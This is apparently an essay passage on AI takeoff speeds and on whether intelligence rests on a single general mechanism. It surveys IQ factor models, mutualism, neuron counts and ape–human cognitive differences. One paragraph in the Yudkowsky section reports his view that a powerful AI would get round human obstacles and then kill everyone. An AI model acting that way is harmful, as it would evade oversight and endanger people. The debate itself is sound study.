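Someone can agree with Yudkowsky that intelligence comes mainly from one general mechanism and still agree with Hanson that AI will improve gradually. On this view the mechanism is a fairly simple learning method, and researchers already have most of it. How much it learns depends on the data and computing power it gets, which grow year by year as companies build bigger computers.

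Language models show how one general learner could improve gradually. Training only pushes a model to predict text, but good predictions require many different skills. The model needs French to predict the next word of a French novel and algebra to predict the next line of a worked algebra problem. It tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, because the common ones reduce its error the most. A single skill might appear quite suddenly, but if 10,000 skills each appear at a different point in training, the total will rise smoothly.

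If, for example, a model's error fell by 10% with each tenfold increase in computing power, a thousandfold increase would cut the error by about 27%. Nobody would have to build the model's skills one at a time, the way Hanson expected people would. But its progress would still be gradual unless someone suddenly used far more computing power or found a far better way for it to learn.

### The brain as a universal learner

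Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, applied this idea to the brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). A universal learning machine starts with a rough initial design, a reward system and a general learning algorithm. Cannell accepts that the brain also has a small library of simple innate circuits, but thinks people learn all their important mental methods. In his account, learning produces the specialised modules that adults have.

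His main evidence is that parts of the cortex can take on new functions. In 2000 a team rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to an area that normally handles sound. The area developed the kind of edge detectors found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. A 2011 brain-scanning study found that blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes process those echoes mostly in what would usually be visual cortex.

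Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to contain a detailed plan of the mind. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If the genome holds 750 megabytes, as Yudkowsky estimated, it has one bit for every 17,000 connections, even if none of it is used for the rest of the body. Genes can specify every connection in a worm with a few hundred neurons, but in a large brain they can only specify a general layout and some patterns to repeat. This rules out an innate wiring diagram, but the brain could still have a lot of innate structure, because a short program can produce a complicated result.

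Some readers objected that specialised areas are in much the same place in everybody, and that people don't always recover an ability after brain damage. Cannell replied that the visual area might be where it is because signals from the eyes arrive there. He added that brain damage also destroys what the brain has learned, and that people often relearn lost skills using other areas. He called the evidence from rewired brains decisive against innate specialised circuits in the cortex. That seems too strong, since seeing and hearing may need similar processing, and a ferret that sees with its auditory cortex is weak evidence that people learn to reason from scratch.

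### Cannell's exchange with Ruthenis

Cannell later argued about what this implies for AI with Thane Ruthenis, who thinks general intelligence is all or nothing. Cannell said that all mammals have the same basic brain architecture and that the human brain is essentially a larger version of it, though the comparison with other primates may or may not support this. He concluded that building AI doesn't require discovering a hard secret, because researchers have known most of the architecture for decades and new abilities appear as systems get bigger.

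Cannell used culture to explain why humans have achieved so much more than other animals. An animal without language learns little beyond what it can pick up in one lifetime, whereas a child can learn what many earlier generations discovered. He agreed that this change was abrupt but thought it could happen only once, because AI systems already learn from what people have written and so have no similar leap left to make.

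Ruthenis accepted that the brain learns most of its methods from scratch and that the learning algorithm might be simple. But he pointed out that a learner's design affects which methods it can find. A network that connected every unit to every other could not match a modern language model, at least at a practical size. He thought that some learners could acquire a method for general intelligence, but that language models could not. If so, the store of human knowledge makes a jump more likely, because once somebody found the right design, an AI could skip the centuries that people spent building up a culture.

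Ruthenis also asked whether Cannell thought people learn to add just by memorising the answer to every sum. Cannell said most people memorise the sums of single digits and learn a short procedure for longer numbers. So both men thought learners acquire procedures as well as facts. Cannell added that a universal learner could acquire any procedure given enough computing power, data and time.

"Enough" could be an impractical amount, though. A system that can learn anything in principle may still learn slowly, just as a Turing-complete computer may run slowly. A learner that needed a thousandth of the data could cause a jump in progress even if existing learners were already universal. Another participant mentioned experiments in which mice given human glial cells, which support neurons, learned some tasks faster. Cannell admitted that he would not have predicted this, though he wondered whether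 the tests were fair. If the result holds up, brains of the same size can differ in how well they learn.

Cannell considered GPT-4 the best confirmation of his theory. He thought it was at least as capable as the language areas of a human brain would be alone, and that researchers would soon fix its weakness at planning. But GPT-4 couldn't settle his argument with Ruthenis, because Ruthenis also expected language models to be useful before somebody found the missing design.

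### Christiano's argument for continuity

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for gradual progress without relying on how the brain works. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, so the better one would arrive in a world that had changed enormously. Paul Christiano told readers that he disagreed with many of Hanson's claims about intelligence being messy and having lots of parts, and thought they distracted from this argument, which he considered the best reason to expect gradual progress.

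The argument for gradual progress is that competition should lead companies to build the intermediate systems. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a less powerful AI that could still transform the economy, because its owners would have had six months of extraordinary profits.

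Christiano considered whether AI needs a "secret sauce", an insight without which everything else achieves little. He thought that such an insight had rarely been the last thing a technology needed, and that AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. Nuclear weapons were the biggest exception he knew of. When a reader suggested that a better algorithm might suddenly make some problems about 100 times quicker to solve, he asked for an example that had mattered economically. He said that one good example would change his view a little, and that he would probably change it a lot if such examples were common.

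He didn't think a threshold of generality would cause a jump either. If the ability to learn anything is very useful, developers will want it early, even in a system that is slow or expensive, so the first AI to cross the threshold would be weak. He thought chimpanzees were a poor comparison because evolution never selected them for doing science or building machines. A trait can change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve it, but AI developers are trying to make their systems useful.

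History gives this argument some support. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that lesser-known advances came before many of the famous ones. But he also found that the first version of a new technology nearly always has very little practical value, and that it then improves very quickly. This makes a single leap from nothing to great power unlikely, but it is awkward for Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. (Korzekwa says that he did not check rigorously how widely these patterns hold.)

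### Yudkowsky's answer

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage, and his comments were published with the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that worse AIs would come first, but denied that an AI with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one but produced practically no power. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their famous aeroplane were not versions of it that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

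He also returned to his argument that only a small change in design separated humans from chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability but produced engineers anyway, so changes with such large effects must exist. Developers might come across such a change before weaker systems had transformed the economy.

Obstacles outside the AI itself could create thresholds too. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if regulators still take months to approve it. Yudkowsky therefore expected world economic growth to stay close to its usual rate until an AI was powerful enough to get round such obstacles. He thought the AI would then kill everyone. If he is right, people could not use economic statistics to see this coming.

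Another of his objections concerned AI that improves itself. In a chain reaction where each generation has 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of the original after 10,000 generations. If the multiplier is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. The huge effect of such a small change is a reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but it would apply whether the AI had one main part or thousands.

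Yudkowsky conceded it was very plausible that the first AI to become general would have a less sophisticated brain than our ancestors had when they became general. He also thought that training on large data sets led to somewhat more gradual progress than evolution had. But he said that such a system might have abilities early humans lacked, such as writing code, so it could still become dangerous quickly.

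His examples show that a series of small technical steps can produce a sudden change in results, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens when many well-funded teams want the same result. Several companies are now racing to build general AI, and each would profit from a version slightly better than its rivals'. Christiano's argument is strongest under these conditions. It would still fail if one team found something that made its AI far better and the others had no useful intermediate version to build.

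### Davidson's numbers

Tom Davidson turned the gradual view into a forecast in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His unit was effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

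He first estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train the second kind of AI than the first. The evidence he had was rough, and different parts of it gave very different answers:

- **Earlier language models.** OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold.
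- **Brain size.** People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. A tenfold increase amounts to about 24 such steps, or 120 points, which seemed to him enough to close the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute, so this suggests a gap of only about 100-fold.
- **Length of tasks.** If AI could learn 20% of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needed examples lasting a month to learn the rest, the gap could be more than 100,000-fold.

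Davidson settled on 10,000-fold but thought anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold was plausible. He then estimated how fast effective compute would grow as companies spent more, bought better chips and improved their algorithms. In a simple calculation it grew about 3.2-fold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in eight years.

His fuller model gave about 12 years if AI did none of the work, and about five if it gradually took over research and other jobs, because AI would then speed up its own improvement. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years. A tenth of the runs gave less than ten months, and a tenth gave more than 12 years.

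We can't use these figures to judge whether progress will be gradual, because the model assumes that it will be. It assumes that AI improves continuously with research, and that the ideas of 2020 would have been enough to build fully capable AI given a vast amount of computing power. Davidson's own forecast allowed for some kinds of jump, and gave a 10% chance that the change would take less than about four months. The model also doesn't require a single general learner. Davidson wrote that the AI able to do every task could be one system or many narrow ones, and that many narrow ones probably fitted the model better.

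Davidson's forecast, like Hanson's, is gradual but not slow. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He thought a slow takeoff would bring large effects sooner, because weaker systems would change the world before the most powerful ones arrived.

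Davidson's 10,000-fold estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it relied on comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 and forecasters have since had several years of results from much stronger models. In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson (2024) turned to what would happen once AI could do all AI research by itself. He guessed that better software, including algorithms, data and tools, had produced about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and he thought software progress might then speed up dramatically.

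## Whether correlated test scores show a single mechanism

A single shared mechanism would explain why scores on different mental tests correlate, but it is not the only possible explanation. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) credits the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson with realising by 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's general factor.

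### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson supposed that the mind contains a large pool of elements, which he called bonds. A bond might be an inherited trait, a habit or a piece of knowledge; he never settled on which. People differ in how strong each bond is, and the bonds are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test uses some of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of those bonds.

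Suppose the pool has 1,000 elements and each test uses a random half of them. On average, half of the 500 elements in one test are also in any other test, so two tests share about 250. If all the elements vary equally, the correlation between the tests is the number of elements they share divided by the number each one uses, which is 250/500, or 0.5.

Suppose that people take ten of these tests. Each column in the table of correlations contains a single 1 and nine 0.5s, which add up to 5.5, and the whole table adds up to 55. By the same method as for Spearman's table, each test's loading is 5.5/√55, or 0.74. The loadings are all equal, so the weights don't need adjusting, and the first principal component accounts for 0.74 squared, or 55%, of the variance. The general factor in real test scores accounts for about as much, but this imaginary mind has no general mechanism, because no element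 contributes more than one five-hundredth of any test.

Tests can also use different shares of the pool. A test that uses 800 elements and one that uses 200 will share about 160, so their correlation is 160 divided by the square root of 800 × 200, or 0.4. In general, the expected correlation is √p × √q, where p and q are the fractions of the pool that the two tests use. Each correlation is therefore the product of two numbers, one for each test, which is the pattern Spearman took as a sign of a single factor. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

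In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a less tidy version. He made up 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were common to all the tests. In one run with 1,000 simulated people, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, though the average over 1,000 runs was 29%. A standard check found no need for a second factor in that run. Shalizi admits that a single factor fits his simulated tests too well, because real IQ tests fail the same check. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with one another more than a single factor can explain.

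Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of g, identified three other problems with random sampling, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues listed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test ought to draw on only a few of the mind's elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly. And an injury that destroyed a random tenth of the elements would lower every score by about a tenth, whereas real brain injuries can remove one ability and spare others.

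Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that an element able to help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. This seems unfair if each element does so little, because a thousand small contributors are not a general core. Tredoux's better objection is that a difficult problem has steps that depend on one another. Something has to choose and order the steps, and Thomson's model leaves that out.

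### Mutualism

Van der Maas and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam proposed a different explanation, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. For instance, a good short-term memory helps a child develop strategies for solving problems, and better strategies let the child use that memory more efficiently.

They compare the mind to a lake. If we measured water quality, fish and plants in many lakes, we might find that some lakes were better in every respect. We could extract a general factor from the measurements, but a biologist would not have to conclude that a single substance makes lakes good. The measurements could be correlated because clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on.

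The equation for the growth of each ability comes from models of species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. The number aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from other abilities, which depends on things like the size of the brain systems behind it. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability approaches Kᵢ. The second part adds the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

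Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so an ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. If 16 abilities each have a limit of 3 and help one another with a strength of 0.05, each ends up at the level x where x = 3 + (15 × 0.05)x. That level is 12, four times what each would reach alone. If one person's limit for memory is 4 instead of 3, their memory ends up about 1.14 higher and each of their other 15 abilities about 0.19 higher. The 0.19 is small, but every ability receives help like this from 15 others.

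Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were unrelated to one another. When the abilities did not boost one another's growth, they did not correlate. When they did so with a strength of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. When the researchers made the boost stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, they also got group factors with a general factor above them, as in real tests.

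In this model, two people can have the same high general score for different reasons. One may have an exceptionally high limit for memory, and the other for language. If g had a single cause, both would have more of the same thing.

### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, keep Thomson's idea that different tests use some of the same mental processes, but not his assumption that this overlap is random. They think each test uses some processes specific to its subject, such as words or shapes, and some of the executive processes studied in research on working memory. Tests of every kind need executive processes, so tests share these far more often than they share the specific ones.

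As a simplified example, suppose each test uses 20 of 30 executive processes and 20 of the 30 processes for its own subject. Two tests on different subjects share about 13 of their 40 processes, so they correlate at about 0.33. Two tests on the same subject share about 27, so they correlate at about 0.67. All the correlations are positive, but tests on the same subject cluster together, which Thomson's simple model couldn't explain. The theory also helps answer Jensen and Eysenck's objections. A narrow test can have a high loading if it requires a lot of control, and repeating digits backwards takes more control than repeating them forwards.

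Kovacs and Conway also simulated test scores from their theory without including a general ability, and a model with a general factor at the top still fitted the scores.

Kovacs and Conway's evidence against a single ability includes brain injuries that damage verbal skills but not spatial ones, or the reverse. They argue that this couldn't happen if a person used one general ability for both. But a person might use a general mechanism together with a verbal or spatial one, and an injury to the spatial mechanism would then affect only spatial tests. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge a reply like this but don't find it convincing.

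Critics of the single-mechanism view also point to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Scores on Raven's matrices have risen by as much as 15 points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose by only two or three points in half a century. Some g theorists answer that the rise has nothing to do with g, but James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, disputed this.

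A reply in the same journal issue is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). That claim has some merit. Kovacs and Conway deny that there is one general ability, but they accept that people use a group of general-purpose processes for very different tasks. Someone building a mind on their plan would still have to work out how those processes operate.

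### Genetic evidence

Twin studies provide some of the best evidence for a common cause. Researchers compare identical and non-identical twins to estimate the genetic correlation between two abilities, which is the extent to which the same genes influence both. According to *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities*, scores on diverse abilities correlate at about 0.30 on average, but the genetic correlations are consistently above 0.50. Trzaskowski, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *DNA Evidence for Strong Genome-Wide Pleiotropy of Cognitive and Learning Abilities*, also found strong genetic overlap between abilities using DNA from 2,500 unrelated people.

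Shared genes don't have to mean a shared mechanism, though. Suppose each element in Thomson's pool of 1,000 has its own genes, which affect nothing else. Two tests that share half their elements also share half their genes, so the genetic correlation is 0.5. And if mutualism is right, a gene that directly improves only memory will also affect vocabulary and reasoning, because a better memory helps them grow.

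Critics of a single general factor also have genetic evidence. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* analysed 12 tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A model with three correlated genetic factors fit the data better than a model with one, scoring 0.96 against 0.71 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want about 0.95.

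This counts against Spearman's original theory, in which one factor explains all the correlations, but most modern g theorists already expect broad abilities below the general factor. The three genetic factors correlate with one another, two of them at 0.65, so there could be a general factor above them. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* likewise reports that the best-fitting model is a hierarchy with verbal and non-verbal groups. The genetic studies show that many of the same genes matter for different abilities, but that is consistent with all the models.

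### Training and development

The narrow gains people make from practice don't help us choose between Thomson's model and g. People who practise a mental task usually get much better at that task but not at unrelated ones, and studies of working-memory training have had mixed results. In Thomson's example, if practising one test strengthened all 500 of its elements, scores on any other test would improve half as much. But a supporter of Thomson could reply that practice mainly teaches people how to do a particular test, and a g theorist can say almost the same thing, that practice improves skill at the test without raising g.

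Under mutualism, training one ability need not improve the others much. The final levels in the model don't depend on where the abilities start, so extra vocabulary lessons would have only a temporary effect unless they also raised the child's limit for vocabulary or some other ability. Even if they raised the vocabulary limit, each of the other 15 abilities in the example would gain only about a sixth as much as vocabulary. Researchers would have to follow many children for years to detect such a small effect.

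Studies of how abilities develop are more informative. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a 1949 study in which performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18, though the correlation became high later in childhood. Their model predicts this, because the limits determine the final scores but have little influence until the abilities have grown. However, tests for babies and teenagers measure very different things, which weakens the result as evidence against a common cause.

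*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) compared mutualism with two rivals, a general factor and the theory that people invest their reasoning ability in acquiring knowledge, using two rounds of tests on the same teenagers and young adults. The mutualism model fitted best. People who began with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and people who began with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. The effects were modest, at 0.20 and 0.14, and explained about 4% and 2% of the differences in improvement.

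Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. They also ran a simulation to check that, if one of the rival theories had been true, data like theirs would have favoured it.

These studies are good evidence that abilities help each other develop, but nobody changed one ability to see what happened to the other. A general ability to learn might also explain why people who do well on one test improve faster on another. The studies covered only two abilities, and they don't rule out that abilities both help each other and depend on a common mechanism.

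### Differences between people and the design they share

Even if researchers proved that g has a single cause, they might learn little about how the mind is built. A factor describes how people differ, but everyone who takes an IQ test has the same basic brain design. Jensen himself wrote that one could discover a process by observing one person, but a factor "only by observing a number of persons". Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would not have g, because there would be nobody left to differ from.

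A good comparison is the factor analysis of car models in Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth*, where the main factor is roughly size. Bigger cars cost more, weigh more, have more horsepower and use more fuel. Size is a useful summary of how the models differ, but an engineer couldn't use it to learn how an engine works, because all the cars have engines and the factor only describes differences between them.

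A single cause can also produce a large general factor in a system with many unrelated parts. If 1,000 computers had the same design but different clock speeds, and each ran the same ten programs with no code in common, the faster machines would finish every program sooner. One factor would then account for nearly all the variance in speed. That factor would have a physical cause, clock speed, but the ten programs would still be separate. Human minds could likewise be made of thousands of modules and still show a large general factor if the quality of neurons varied from person to person.

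Hanson used a similar argument against Yudkowsky's appeal to the general factor. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he suggested three other explanations for the correlations:

- **Brain chemistry.** Some resource that the whole brain uses might vary between people, like the clock speed of the computers.
- **Complementary abilities.** Being good at one task might make a person better at others, which is close to mutualism.
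- **Choice of partner.** If people who are good with words tend to have children with people who are good with numbers, the children will tend to inherit both talents. The two abilities would then correlate even if no gene affected both.

Hanson concluded that there is little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that people with low IQs lack. The genetic evidence fits this. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* links general cognitive function to 148 separate places in the genome, and scores that combined people's genetic variants predicted at most 4.3% of the variation in cognitive function. These results look much more like the effect of many small influences than of a part that only some people have.

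If Hanson is right, the gap between an average person and a brilliant one is not an example of what a better architecture can do. This removes one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden jump. But it doesn't show that there is no general core, because everybody might have the same one. The evidence for a core would then have to come from studies of how people think or from comparisons with animals whose brains have a different design. (A similar problem arises with AI. As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out, models' scores might correlate because of a shared mechanism or because the models learned from much the same text.)

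### What would settle the question

More correlations of the usual kind won't show which explanation of g is right. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at the scores themselves. If three factors explained ten tests, people's scores, apart from random error, would lie on a flat three-dimensional surface in the ten-dimensional space of possible scores. If thousands of independent elements explained the tests, the scores could lie anywhere in that space. He isn't sure this would work in practice, because real scores contain a lot of random error.

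An experiment would be more convincing. To establish a single cause, researchers would have to find a brain property, change it, and show that people's scores on every test changed in proportion to the test's loading on the general factor. No known property comes close to explaining the whole factor. Kovacs and Conway report that a promising candidate, the condition of the white matter that connects brain regions, explains only about 10% of its variance. To establish mutualism, researchers would have to permanently improve one ability in a random group of young children and find that other abilities grew more as a result. To establish process overlap theory, they would have to identify the processes each test uses and correctly predict which tests correlate most.

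Whether the mind has a general core is a separate question that requires evidence about what happens inside one person. Suppose researchers could briefly switch off the multiple demand network in a healthy volunteer. If she could still see, speak and do familiar tasks but could no longer solve new problems of any kind, that would be strong evidence for a general core. If switching off different groups of neurons within the network stopped her from solving different kinds of problem, the network would look more like a collection of specialised parts that happen to be close together.

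## What changed between apes and humans

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump relies heavily on humans having achieved far more than chimpanzees with nearly the same brain. Hanson has said he could change his mind if there were evidence that human brains differ from other primates' in important architectural ways. So both need to know what evolution changed after the two species separated. Researchers have proposed three main answers: human brains have more of what ape brains already had, they have a new part, or they differ mainly in letting people learn much more from one another.

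### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way of counting the cells in a whole brain. Her team turns the brain into a soup in which the cell nuclei float freely, and counts them in small samples. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports an average of 86 billion neurons for humans, and predicts 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

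Humans have about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain the size of ours. Primate brains pack neurons with unusual efficiency. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a brain as heavy as ours would have only about 12 billion neurons.

The total number of neurons can't be all that matters, because elephants have more than humans. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. That leaves about six billion for the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has 16 billion, compared with nine billion in gorillas and orangutans and six to seven billion in chimpanzees, according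 to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. The prefrontal region, which is important for planning and abstract thought, has the same share of cortical neurons in humans as in other primates.

The human average of about 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all male. A post on the website of Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, also gives another researcher's guess of about 40 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the counting method, which he had helped to develop. An error in the method would probably affect the counts for other primates too, so comparisons between species are more reliable than the totals.

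Going from 28 billion neurons to 86 billion takes only 1.6 doublings. The number of neurons depends largely on how many cells in the embryo produce them and for how long. If each extra round of cell division doubled the number of these cells, two extra rounds would be more than enough. Evolution could have done this with very little new genetic information, which fits Yudkowsky's point that it had little time to build complex new machinery.

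Food may have been the main obstacle to evolving a brain with more neurons. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so the human brain uses about 516, a quarter of what the body needs. Apes on a raw diet already spend much of the day feeding and could hardly eat enough to support 60 billion more neurons. She thinks cooking removed this limit, because cooked food provides more energy and takes less time to eat.

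Her estimates from fossil skulls show neuron numbers rising over a long period. *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* had 62 billion, and Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion, which is within the modern range. So our ancestors and their relatives had about as many neurons as we do for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Neuron numbers may explain why people could invent farming, but not why it took so long.

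### A larger capacity for information

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) build on the idea of a bigger brain, proposing that evolution increased the amount of information the whole brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time. They object that rival theories each choose a different special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, and that none explains why people also do better at simple tests of learning and memory. The table shows some of the comparisons they use.

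| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out of three objects: trials needed to reach 90% correct | 203 at ages 3 to 5, 96 at age 6 | 2,208 for chimpanzees, 3,508 for monkeys |
| Telling sequences apart: trials needed to reach 90% correct | 30 | 400 for macaques |
| Remembering a sequence of locations: longest sequence above chance | 6 | 3 or 4 for baboons |
| Learning to recognise pictures | 2,500 in five hours | 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years for baboons |

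The gap between chimpanzees and humans isn't always large. In one test, numerals from 1 to 9 flashed on a screen and chimpanzees had to touch their locations in numerical order. After a year of practice, the chimpanzees did about as well as people when five numerals were shown. With six, they got 65% right, compared with 80% for people.

These comparisons show that humans have a broad advantage, but they don't show that greater capacity causes it. A brain with a better learning method would also need fewer trials. Unlike the apes, the children in these studies had language and sometimes instructions. Crows and their relatives provide better evidence for the theory. Their brains are small and laid out very differently from a monkey's, but their neurons are packed about as densely as a primate's, and the birds perform about as well as monkeys on many tasks. The number of neurons may therefore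 matter more than their exact arrangement.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also have to explain how more capacity could let people do things that apes can't do at all. One explanation is that some patterns appear only in longer sequences. An animal that can remember only three letters of ABAB can't see that AB repeats. In a computer model of rule learning, learners had to hold about four or five items in memory to find a rule shorter than the sequence itself. With less memory, they could only memorize each sequence.

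They think the same limit explains what happened when researchers taught a child and a bonobo to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. During nine months of testing at age two, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", but had trouble with requests such as "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which require keeping more things in mind.

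Computer science has a sharper example of how a small increase in a general resource can have a sudden effect. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a fixed amount of memory could handle. It can't check whether a row of As is followed by the same number of Bs, because the count has no upper limit. With somewhat more memory, it can recognise new kinds of pattern. However, this theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, while every animal has a finite memory and lifespan, and it doesn't tell us whether apes are just below such a threshold.

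### How uniform the cortex is

Evolution may have mainly added more cortex. The extra tissue would be more useful if every part of the cortex learns in much the same way, because it could then do whatever the animal needed. The ferrets that learned to see with their auditory cortex are evidence for a common way of learning, and so is the size of the genome, which is far too small to specify each connection separately.

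However, different areas of the cortex have different cell structures, and each area is in roughly the same place in everybody. The main visual area has a thick layer of cells that receive signals originating in the eyes. The adult motor area has hardly any such layer, but has some giant neurons whose fibres run to the spinal cord. Herculano-Houzel's team also found that the number of neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex differs at least threefold between primate species. Researchers had once believed it was about 147,000 in every mammal.

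The two sets of findings are compatible if the brain uses one basic learning method with different settings in different areas, much as a developer might use the same kind of neural network for pictures and speech but change its layer sizes. Growth in brain size might even make the regions more separate, because a smaller proportion of neurons in larger primate brains have long-distance connections.

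The connections between brain areas can also change while the areas themselves stay much the same. Martins and Di Paolo (2017), in *Hierarchy, multidomain modules, and the evolution of intelligence*, give the example of the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links language areas in the temporal and frontal lobes. They call it a discontinuity in the evolution of brain architecture and think a strict choice between modules and g leaves out such cases. A new connection could give old areas new abilities without adding many neurons or a new module.

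### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that humans have a new ability on top of the mind they share with other animals. Animals notice relations between things they can perceive, such as one object being bigger than another. According to Penn and his colleagues, only humans reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although neither the animals nor their homes look alike.

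Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, an animal that sees two identical objects, AA, has to choose BB over CD. If it sees EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this test. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass by choosing the display that looks as varied as the first, without having the concepts "same" and "different".

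In a 2001 study, two baboons and two people did this test with displays of 16 icons. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 if the icons are all alike and log₂16, or 4, if they are all different. When the researchers used only two icons, a "same" display still had an entropy of 0, but a "different" display had an entropy of only log₂2, or 1. The baboons still did well on "same" displays but fell to chance on "different" ones, as one would expect if they were judging variety. The people were hardly affected. The study had only four subjects, but other experiments with pigeons and baboons also found that the animals did better with larger displays.

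Penn and his colleagues think people can separate a role from whatever fills it. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" can put Mary in John's place and keep the same idea of loving. People can also think of a mother as anyone who has a certain relation to a child, whatever she looks like, and see how being a grandmother relates to being a mother. They found no good evidence that animals do this. They think this ability underlies human language, tool-making and understanding of other minds, and that language alone doesn't explain it. An ape with scheming rivals would benefit from reasoning about causes and motives even if it couldn't tell anyone its conclusions.

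Some linguists prefer a narrower candidate, the ability to join two units into a new unit and then join that to something else. For example, a speaker joins "ate" to "marshmallows", then joins "Wendy" to the result. Some propose that a single mutation produced this ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that monkeys can learn to group symbols hierarchically with extra training, that crows do at least as well as the monkeys, and that children with better working memory do it more readily. People also quickly reach a limit in following nested phrases, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed."

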